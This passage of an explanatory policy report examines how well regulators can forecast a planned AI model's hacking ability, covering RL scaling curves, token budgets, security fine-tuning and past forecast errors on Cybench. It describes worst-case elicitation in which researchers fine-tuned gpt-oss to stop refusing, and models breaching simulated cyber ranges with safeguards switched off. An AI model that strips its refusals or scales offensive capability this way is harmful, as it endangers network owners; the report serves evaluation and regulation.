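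The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice question sets, so the factor of 12 does not apply directly to hacking. Developers choose data partly by checking which text raises benchmark scores, and a filter tuned to multiple-choice questions might discard records of long technical work that a hacking agent would learn from. Patel and Han also studied only public text, not the synthetic data that leading companies now use widely.

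A regulator would need far more information than developers usually publish to use data quality in a forecast. Anthropic's public summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, says that the company pretrained the model on "large, diverse datasets". Even a confidential list of sources, with the share of code and web text, would not show how good the text was. Results from two small trial runs would be more useful, one on the planned data and one on a public dataset, with the same compute and tests. The difference in results would let the regulator estimate the data's value before the main run, though the estimate would become less reliable as the gap in scale between the trial runs and the main run grew.

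### What architecture adds

Most large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many small networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The technical report *Kimi K2* describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, its training compute was about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters instead would overestimate the compute by a factor of about 31.

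Outsiders cannot make this calculation for its successor, Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists the active parameter count as undisclosed. According to Moonshot AI's model card, the model uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, or 1.8%, but the share of active parameters is higher because other parts of such a model process every token. A regulator with the training plan could at least check the developer's compute figure.

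The model card also credits the new architecture with making Kimi K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* says that better training and data recipes also contributed, so the architecture's share is unclear. On the same assumption of one logit per tenfold increase in compute, a 2.5-fold efficiency gain would raise a predicted score from 30% to 39%. A regulator should allow for that, but the 2.5 figure describes training in general, not cyber capability specifically. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether a mixture-of-experts model hacks better or worse than a dense model with the same loss.

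Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, should matter more for hacking than for short questions, because an agent in a long attack has to remember which machines it has explored and what it has tried. Kimi K3 can take in a million tokens, and part of its new architecture reduces the memory and computation needed for long inputs. But Irregular found open models weakest at keeping long operations coherent, so a large context window is not enough. UK AISI's longest tests allow up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so an agent with a million-token window would have to summarise or discard most of its record. How well it does this depends on its training and on the testers' software.

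A tokenizer can change a model's cyber score without changing its ability, because testers usually limit the number of tokens. In the earlier example, two tokenizers split the same passage into 320 and 250 tokens. Under a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the model with the first tokenizer gets 22% less text to work with. No published study appears to have measured how much this affects hacking results. A forecaster who knows the planned tokenizer could adjust for the difference, or avoid it by stating the limit in characters or cost.

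## How much capability is added after pretraining?

When pretraining starts, nobody knows exactly how much reinforcement learning the finished model will receive, what tools and token budgets its users will give it, or whether someone will fine-tune it for hacking. In the worked example at the end of this section, these choices change the time horizon of one planned model by a factor of about 19. Larger token budgets account for most of that change. Security-specific training has had smaller and less consistent effects.

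### Does reinforcement learning follow a scaling law?

Hacking suits reinforcement learning because a program can easily check whether the model has captured a flag or gained access to a machine.

Developers differ widely in how much reinforcement learning they do after pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as on its pretraining. Reflection used more chip-weeks for Beam's reinforcement learning than for its pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, so a company's past practice is a poor guide to how much it will use for its next model.

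Khatri and colleagues looked for a scaling law in more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments. They found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, C_mid is 10,000 chip-hours and B is 1. The model should reach 40% after 10,000 chip-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 100,000.

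Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They did the same for a larger mixture-of-experts model, extrapolating from 16,000 chip-hours to 45,000. They measured success mainly on held-out mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems.

The ceiling depends on the recipe, sometimes on details a training plan might omit. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Some methods that did better with little compute had lower ceilings, so researchers can choose the wrong recipe from a short trial unless they fit the whole curve.

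These curves are much less useful before pretraining. Each one describes a fixed model and dataset. Fitting it requires results from the reinforcement learning run, which cannot start until the pretrained model exists. A developer could fit curves to small models, but Khatri and colleagues found that larger models had higher ceilings, so the developer would also have to predict how the ceiling grows with model size.

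Other research suggests caution about long extrapolations and unfamiliar tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most runs end well before the curve flattens, so a simpler formula, in which the score rises with the logarithm of compute, can fit equally well. Both formulas reliably predicted mathematics scores at up to twice the compute used for fitting, but their predictions for coding and planning varied more because training was noisy. Hacking is probably more like coding and planning than mathematics. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. Nobody appears to have published a reinforcement learning scaling curve for hacking tasks.

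### Does training on security tasks transfer?

OpenAI has released two general models alongside versions with extra security training. The first specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, began as a preview meant mostly to reduce unnecessary refusals, according to The Decoder. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the preview scored 81.9% on CyberGym, a test based on more than 1,500 historical vulnerabilities. The ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, so making the model more willing to help added almost nothing to its score.

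The full version, released in June 2026, did better. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* reports that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, the model scored 39.5%, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. The size of the gain differs even between tests of closely related skills.

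Results for the next specialised model were mixed. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model OpenAI built it from. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym and at finding unknown vulnerabilities, two kinds of task that OpenAI had trained it for. It did worse on another internal test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, and OpenAI attributes the worse result to shorter, less detailed reports.

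On ExploitBench, a harder test than ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the specialised model when both had 300 turns, but the gap narrowed with 600 turns. The specialised model tends to reason at greater length, so a tight limit puts it at a disadvantage. A tester who used only the standard limit could have concluded that security training had made the model worse at developing exploits.

The extra training therefore seems to transfer only partly to tasks it doesn't cover. OpenAI rated both models High for cyber capability, below Critical. Moonshot's comparison is consistent with this, since most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement remained when the company removed the security data. However, all these models had already learned a good deal about security, and a model that had learned little might gain more.

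### Tools and token budgets

On long tasks, the agent software that runs a model's commands can also replace older parts of the record with a summary, so the model can keep working after it fills its context window. This is called compaction, and it lets testers give a model far more tokens than it can read at once.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint research with Irregular on how raising token or turn limits affects models' performance. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns, both with some form of compaction. They found that models from November 2025 onwards could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Older models also gained, but less. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

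Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, which works out to 5.4 points per doubling, so the model would score about 17% with 10 million tokens. If models scoring below 20% were classed as safe, this one would pass at 2 million and 10 million tokens but not at 50 million.

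Ordinary attackers can afford large token budgets. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt, a model that succeeds 30% of the time costs about $33 per success. The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway.

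AISI and Irregular could not precisely separate the model's contribution from the agent software's. They also ran too few attempts to estimate exact success rates. But newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of software, so the software alone cannot explain the difference between generations.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a June 2026 paper by AISI researchers, reports on ten models that attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times each. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that limit was too low to show their full ability. Newer models solved more tasks, solved them more reliably and used fewer tokens per solution. The gains in tasks solved and reliability were largest on the harder tasks.

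The effect of larger token budgets varies greatly between fields. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, nearly doubling the usual budget to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. A forecaster who studied only such problems could wrongly conclude that token budgets hardly matter for hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends reporting capability at a range of budgets instead of a single score. A pre-training forecast could likewise predict the score at, for example, 2 million, 10 million and 50 million tokens.

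### How much can users improve an agent?

Users can also adapt the agent. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) examines what an attacker could achieve with a small, fixed amount of compute and no help from experts or stronger models. It considers five broad options: making more attempts, allowing longer attempts, revising the instructions, improving the agent's workflow, and training the model further on its own successes.

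Researchers started with Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from 2025 with 32 billion parameters, which solved 58% of a set of high-school-level challenges on a single attempt. Using eight hours on one high-end chip, at a cost of less than $36, they raised this score by more than 40% in relative terms, which implies a score of at least 81%. Revising the instructions between attempts gave the largest gain. Further training also helped on new challenges of the same kind, even though the model had only a few successes to learn from.

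The headline gain applies when an attacker can retry after a failure, for example when studying a copy of a program. It compares a single attempt with the best of several, so part of it comes from having more chances. Against a live system that records or blocks failed attempts, the attacker may get only one chance, and Wei and colleagues found that small compute budgets helped less in that setting. The test set also had only 36 fairly easy challenges, and the same effort might achieve much less on hard ones.

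Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number and length of attempts until scores stop rising, and that testers show they have done so. Nobody can run that test on a planned model. A forecaster would have to use the gain measured on an earlier model, but AISI's results suggest that newer models would benefit more.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a well-resourced attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). OpenAI assumed the attacker had technical skill, good training infrastructure and a compute budget of perhaps several million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch.

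The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then used reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, including high-school and college-level ones, and gave the model a command terminal and a web browser. They kept professional challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions. They also tested the model on five cyber ranges.

The training made little difference. Scores on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3. On the cyber ranges, no model succeeded without hints from testers. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on examples of successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

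They give several reasons for the small gain. The original gpt-oss had never refused a task in the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. In a parallel biology test, removing refusals accounted for much of the improvement. The browser helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time, using tools correctly and persisting with a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in these skills, and a few hundred more security exercises did not fix the remaining problems.

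These reasons may not apply to a newer model. One that already handles long tasks well could gain more from security training, as GPT-5.5-Cyber did on ExploitGym. The 2025 result also understates what was possible at the time, because Wallace and colleagues used simple agent software and a fairly small training set with no examples of real unknown vulnerabilities.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before OpenAI ran it on gpt-oss and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days. METR notes that the test did not cover actors with greater resources, such as a start-up that retrained the model extensively and released the new weights for others to build on. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level for cyber capability even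 after the fine-tuning.

Developers have not consistently tested later open-weight models with malicious fine-tuning. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says the company left it out because it assumed that a typical attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. Meta's model solved 10 of the 40 Cybench challenges when given ten attempts at each, with basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt. Meta acknowledges that better tools might reveal more capability and says it intends to include malicious fine-tuning in future tests.

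Thinking Machines Lab came closer to OpenAI's approach with Inkling, released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) mentions a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes tests on versions with refusals suppressed but gives no cyber scores, so outsiders cannot compare the effect with OpenAI's result.

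### A budget of uncertainty

Time horizons offer a rough common unit for these effects. In the curve used earlier, a model with horizon h attempts a task of length t, and its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are

P / (1 − P) = (h/t)^b

If b is 1, the horizon is proportional to the odds. GPT-5.5-Cyber's improvement on ExploitGym, from 25.95% to 39.5%, multiplied the odds by about 1.9. If security training had the same effect on tasks of every length, it would also multiply the horizon by about 1.9.

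Suppose a developer plans a model with a predicted 50% horizon of 2 hours. This low case assumes the planned reinforcement learning, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, basic tools and no extra security training. In the high case, the pretrained model is the same, but the developer finds a better reinforcement learning recipe, users allow 50 million tokens, and someone trains the model further on security tasks.

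| Source of added capability | Low case | High case | Multiplier | Horizon in the high case so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Planned recipe, 52% ceiling | Better recipe, 61% ceiling, as in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues | 1.4 | 2.9 hours |
| Token budget | 2.5 million | 50 million | 7 | 20 hours |
| Security training | None | Same gain as GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym | 1.9 | 38 hours |

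The multiplier for tokens comes from the sevenfold rise in UK AISI's 80% horizon, from 2 to 14 hours. AISI's example of a score rising from 5% to 30% implies a similar multiplier of about 8.

The planned model's horizon is therefore 2 hours in the low case and 38 hours in the high case. UK AISI's simulated corporate attack has an estimated length of 20 hours, and on a task of that length the model would succeed 9% of the time in the low case and 65% in the high case. This 19-fold range in horizon is much wider than the twofold range produced by uncertainty about the doubling time in the earlier example of a model due in nine months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a 19-fold increase would take about 20 months.

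The high case is an illustration, and the true range could be narrower or wider. The three gains may overlap, and if they do, multiplying them overstates the total. The reinforcement learning figure comes from mathematics. A 38-hour horizon is also well beyond the longest task in the suite that UK AISI described in May. If the developer's recipe were no better than planned and nobody added security training, the larger token budget alone would give a horizon of 14 hours.

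A developer could also exceed the high case by doing much more reinforcement learning than planned. Moonshot's additional post-training multiplied Kimi K3's odds of success on exploit tasks by about 8.5, even without security data. If a model's weights are open, another company could do this extra training after release. The table also leaves out better tools and the adaptations that Wei and colleagues studied, because much of the gain from these came from extra attempts, which overlap with the larger token budget.

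A forecast made for a legal purpose has to state which case it assumes. Suppose a rule applies to any model that can complete a 20-hour attack at least half the time. A developer who assumed the low case would predict that the rule won't apply to the planned model, while a regulator who assumed the high case would predict that it will, even if they agreed on everything else about the model. A developer free to choose the case would have a reason to choose the low one.

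The appropriate case depends partly on who will control the model. The developer of a closed model can limit tokens, monitor users and prevent them from fine-tuning it, so a lower case may be reasonable for public access if the developer is bound to keep those limits. The limits would not restrict a thief who copied the weights, and the developer's own staff may have much larger budgets. A developer cannot enforce such limits on an open-weight model, so its forecast should use the high case and allow for better agent software in the years after release.

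To make the forecast checkable, the developer would have to specify the planned reinforcement learning compute, the tools, the token limit, the number of attempts, whether safeguards are on, and how much fine-tuning by others it assumes. If the developer later doubled the reinforcement learning compute, the regulator would need a new forecast, because the original would no longer describe the model being built.

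## How wrong have past forecasts been?

Two forecasts made in the winter of 2024–25 predicted the best score any AI model would reach on the hacking benchmark Cybench a year later. One was 16 percentage points too low and the other was 20 points too low. The same forecasters' predictions for software engineering were closer, at 6 or 7 points too high. No AI company appears to have published a forecast of a planned model's cyber score before training it and then reported the result, so the usual error of a pre-training forecast for hacking is unknown.

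### Six methods tested on past models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting the best score on a benchmark. They used 38 language models and six general benchmarks, which tested areas such as mathematics, science and instruction following, but not hacking.

Each method starts from either a model's pretraining compute or its release date. The simplest methods convert this directly into a score with an S-shaped curve:

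score = σ(ax + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Here x is the release date or the logarithm of compute, and a and b are constants. The other methods predict the model's general ability, z, and then convert that into a score:

z = cx + d

score = σ(ez + f)

Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of general ability. The first, also used by Ruan and colleagues, was the combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. The second was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

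The researchers tested the methods with an expanding-window backtest. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. They counted errors only for frontier models, meaning those that outscored everything released earlier or, in the compute-based tests, everything trained with less compute.

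The table gives the root mean square error of each method in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through combined benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

If errors follow a bell curve, the best method's 80% interval would extend about 10 points on either side of its forecast, and the worst method's about 25 points.

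Forecasts based on release date were more accurate than those based on compute on both routes through general ability, but slightly less accurate on the direct route. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date captures both the growth of training compute and the improvement of training methods. If two companies train models with the same compute a year apart, a forecast based on compute gives both models the same score, while one based on release date gives the later model a higher score to account for the extra year of research. The compute figures also left out reinforcement learning.

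The release date lost its advantage over compute in a separate test on all the later models, not just those at the frontier. Direct predictions from compute had an RMSE of 10.2 points, against 14.6 for predictions from the date. Companies often release large and small models in the same month, and a forecast based only on the date predicts the same result for both. This test is closer to the situation of a forecaster with one company's training plan, so planned compute is still worth using unless the model is likely to be among the best at the time of its release.

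Real forecasts would probably be less accurate than these. The backtests used each model's actual compute and release date, which a forecaster would have to estimate before training. Some backtests predicted periods of only about two months, whereas Beam's pretraining and reinforcement learning alone took about eight weeks. There were also few frontier models, so chance may explain some of the differences between methods, including the poor result for compute through Elo.

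### Scoring the forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used one of these methods to forecast January 2026 results on three agent benchmarks. They chose the method that predicts Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark results from Elo ratings, because companies had mostly stopped disclosing compute, while nearly all leading models had an Elo rating.

They made two forecasts each for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from their own simple harness, which gave 17 models a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness but 62.2% in the best public one.

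Pimpale and colleagues forecast a Cybench score of 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation. For SWE-bench Verified, they forecast 54% and 87%. The best published scores at the end of 2025 were 82% on Cybench and 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The high-elicitation forecast was 16 points too low on Cybench and 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Scoring the low-elicitation forecasts would require running the newer models in the original simple harness, and nobody appears to have published such results.

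An error of 16 points is about 1.7 times the method's backtest RMSE. If errors followed a bell curve, about one in eleven would be at least this large. The miss could be bad luck, or it could reflect the forecast's 11-month horizon, which was much longer than in some of the backtests.

The high-elicitation forecast was off by seven or eight months. It implied that models would reach 82% on Cybench around July 2026, but they did so in November 2025. Pimpale and colleagues expected 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, essentially saturates Cybench. If that means a score of at least 90%, Mythos Preview reached the forecast score at the very beginning of that interval.

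The third benchmark, RE-Bench, consists of seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, where a score of 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 0.73 for January 2026 and 1 around December 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 1.13 by the end of 2025, though on only five of the seven problems. The forecast was for models with little elicitation, so part of this gap may come from better elicitation rather than a forecasting error.

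### Why the errors differed for hacking and software

Differences in elicitation probably explain part of the contrast. By early 2025, developers had worked extensively on agents for SWE-bench Verified, so the high-elicitation forecast already included much of the benefit. Pimpale and colleagues noted that far less work had gone into Cybench, where their two forecasts were only 11 points apart, compared with 33 for SWE-bench Verified. Better tools could therefore raise hacking scores more later in 2025.

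Scores could also rise higher on Cybench than on SWE-bench Verified. Each Cybench challenge had been solved by at least one professional human team. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified problems are flawed, and all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a model could eventually solve 100%, which could have made their software forecast too high even if they had judged the models' ability correctly. However, Epoch AI doubts that flawed problems alone kept the best score near 80%.

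Reasoning models are another reason older trends gave forecasts that were too low. Almost all the data behind the January 2026 forecasts came from models without reasoning training. Some of the researchers considered the estimates too conservative for this reason, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary by Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation where several of them worked. Epoch AI found that its capability index has grown faster since April 2024 and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. A forecaster who fitted one line to data from before and after these changes would underestimate later progress. But reasoning models improved at both software and hacking, so they cannot by themselves explain why one forecast was too low and the other too high.

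### What people expected

Human forecasters made similar errors. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes an AI Digest survey of 421 people, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, although Epoch AI reports that 73% of them claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

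The table compares the survey's median forecasts with those of Pimpale and colleagues. OSWorld tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems.

| Forecaster | Benchmark | Forecast | Best score at end of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, high elicitation | Cybench | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
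| Pimpale and colleagues, high elicitation | SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Survey median | Cybench | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Survey median | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Survey median | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Survey median | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |

The survey's RMSE over these four benchmarks was about 12 points. Its largest error was on hacking, but with only four benchmarks that could be chance. The survey and the statistical forecast are also not independent failures, because both relied on much the same evidence from late 2024.

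Some of the Cybench error came from an outdated starting point. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI testing institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a rise from 35% to 62%, or about 1.1 logits. The same gain in logits from 45% would have given a forecast of 71%, so the outdated figure may account for about 9 of the 20 points of error.

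Epoch AI read several dozen respondents' explanations and suggested two other causes of the errors. Some respondents mainly considered how hard the benchmark seemed and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, so their forecasts reflected what they thought companies would disclose as well as what they thought models could do.

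New evidence soon suggested that the survey's forecast was too low. By May 2025, OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, had scored 70% on the company's professional capture-the-flag test, where o1 had scored 23%. Nine people also forecast the Cybench result on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the latest estimate shown for *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* is 82.6%, almost exactly right. But participants could keep updating their answers as results came out, a large advantage over anyone who must fix a forecast before training begins. Their estimate therefore does not show that they had foreseen the score a year earlier.

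Expecting faster progress on every benchmark would not have corrected the errors. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the organisation's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 in the survey and did particularly well on Cybench. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high. The blog Planned Obsolescence also reports that the benchmark forecasts its author registered in December 2024 were somewhat too high overall. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later.

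The survey's median respondent also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium by the end of 2025. OpenAI did so with Deep Research, before it replaced that rating system in April. The forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored, but one yes-or-no question is weak evidence of the forecasters' skill. They also had to predict OpenAI's judgement, not just the model's ability.

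AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January, and its forecasts cannot be fully scored until the year ends.

### A longer record of underestimates

Forecasters were underestimating progress on AI benchmarks before they made the cyber forecasts. In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected the best score to reach about 13% by mid-2022, and it reached about 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later study covering MATH, the academic exam MMLU and the reading test QuALITY. Experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, also underestimated progress in that study.

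Experts may still be underestimating the pace of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. UK AISI's trend for hacking tasks suggests a much earlier date. If the 80% horizon starts at 2 hours and doubles every 4.7 months, it would reach eight hours in less than ten months. Hacking results can't show whether a software forecast is wrong, but METR's software horizons have been doubling slightly faster than UK AISI's cyber horizons.

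### What a wrong doubling time does to a forecast

UK AISI revised its doubling time from eight months to 4.7, which shows how quickly an error in a trend can grow. UK AISI warns that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction", so the figures below show the error someone else would have made by extrapolating it.

If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of d₁ months and the true one is d₂, the actual horizon after T months will differ from the forecast by a factor of

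2^(T/d₂ − T/d₁)

The table applies this to UK AISI's two estimates. The last column shows the error as a test score, which is the model's actual success rate on a task that the forecaster expected it to complete half the time. This rate comes from the earlier success curve with b set to 1.

| Months ahead | Growth with 8-month doubling | Growth with 4.7-month doubling | Actual horizon divided by forecast | Actual success on a task forecast at 50% |
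|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 1.4 | 59% |
| 12 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 2.1 | 67% |
| 18 | 4.8 times | 14.2 times | 3.0 | 75% |
| 24 | 8 times | 34.4 times | 4.3 | 81% |

A one-year forecast would therefore have been 17 points too low on such a task, about as large as the actual errors on Cybench. The benchmarks and methods differ, so the similarity is partly a coincidence.

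The institute checked its 4.7-month estimate by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times from 4.1 to 5.0 months. After a year, forecasts based on those two extremes differ by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2.1 for the revision from eight months to 4.7. The check shows how much the estimate depends on each model, but not how much it would change with a different starting date or a change in the pace of progress. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded even the 4.7-month trend.

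### Expectations of governments and developers

Government agencies and AI companies have also published expectations about hacking, but usually in words that are hard to score. In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered it unlikely that attackers would achieve the more advanced uses of AI before 2025. In its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected skilled people to remain involved. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%.

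Test results from late 2026 make that second judgement look too cautious. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route to the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in all 12 runs. But the network was simulated, and the models' safeguards were switched off. The NCSC had not specified what would count as an advanced attack or whether one in a test would be enough, so its forecast cannot be clearly judged right or wrong.

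The NCSC did warn in the same assessment that "technical surprise is likely". In June 2026, it joined partner agencies from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in warning that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated within months (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). By December, the NCSC had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

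Even the people who built the cyber range Zero Energy overestimated how long it would remain unsolved. They spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, which gave little warning that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, would succeed in all 11 runs that finished.

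When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated that another company would take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities. About a month later, GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" and did better on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

Whether Anthropic's forecast was wrong depends on which version of Mythos Preview counts and what "similar" means. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used a weaker internal checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much better at developing exploits, so Anthropic's lead was longer than those comparisons suggested. Scoring the forecast would have required Anthropic to name a checkpoint, a test and a score in advance.

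### Forecasts for one planned model

None of these results gives the error rate for a pre-training forecast of one model's hacking ability. Anthropic predicted when rivals would catch up with a model it had already trained. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss and part of its programming performance from smaller models, but not its ability to hack. Developers may keep internal forecasts of cyber scores, but outsiders cannot judge the accuracy of those forecasts without seeing the original predictions and the results, including any failures.

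Comparing finished models with the cyber trend gives some idea of how far a single model can depart from expectations. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a seven-month lead corresponds to a horizon about 2.8 times as long as expected, and a three-month lead to one about 1.6 times as long. This conversion is rough, because the index mostly measures exploit writing, not task length.

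A model's departure from the trend can add to an error in the trend itself. If a forecaster extrapolated the eight-month doubling time for a year, but the true doubling time was 4.7 months and the planned model was seven months ahead of the true trend, the model's time horizon would be about 5.8 times the forecast. It would complete about 85% of the tasks on which the forecaster expected it to succeed half the time.

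Researchers studied Mythos Preview's lead because it was unusually large. Other models, such as Opus 4.7 and Kimi K3, were weaker at hacking than their general ability suggested. To estimate the typical error for one planned model, researchers would need forecasts for many models, recorded before training and scored whether or not the models turned out to be unusual.

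## Is a forecast this uncertain good enough for a legal trigger?

A forecast that is typically off by a factor of two is good enough to require light precautions, such as early notice and outside tests, but rarely good enough to justify blocking a training run. A trigger is a measurable condition that starts a legal duty, and it needs more certainty when the duty is more burdensome. Lawmakers have mostly avoided forecasts by using training compute as the trigger, but in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below the main American threshold.

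### Two ways to be wrong

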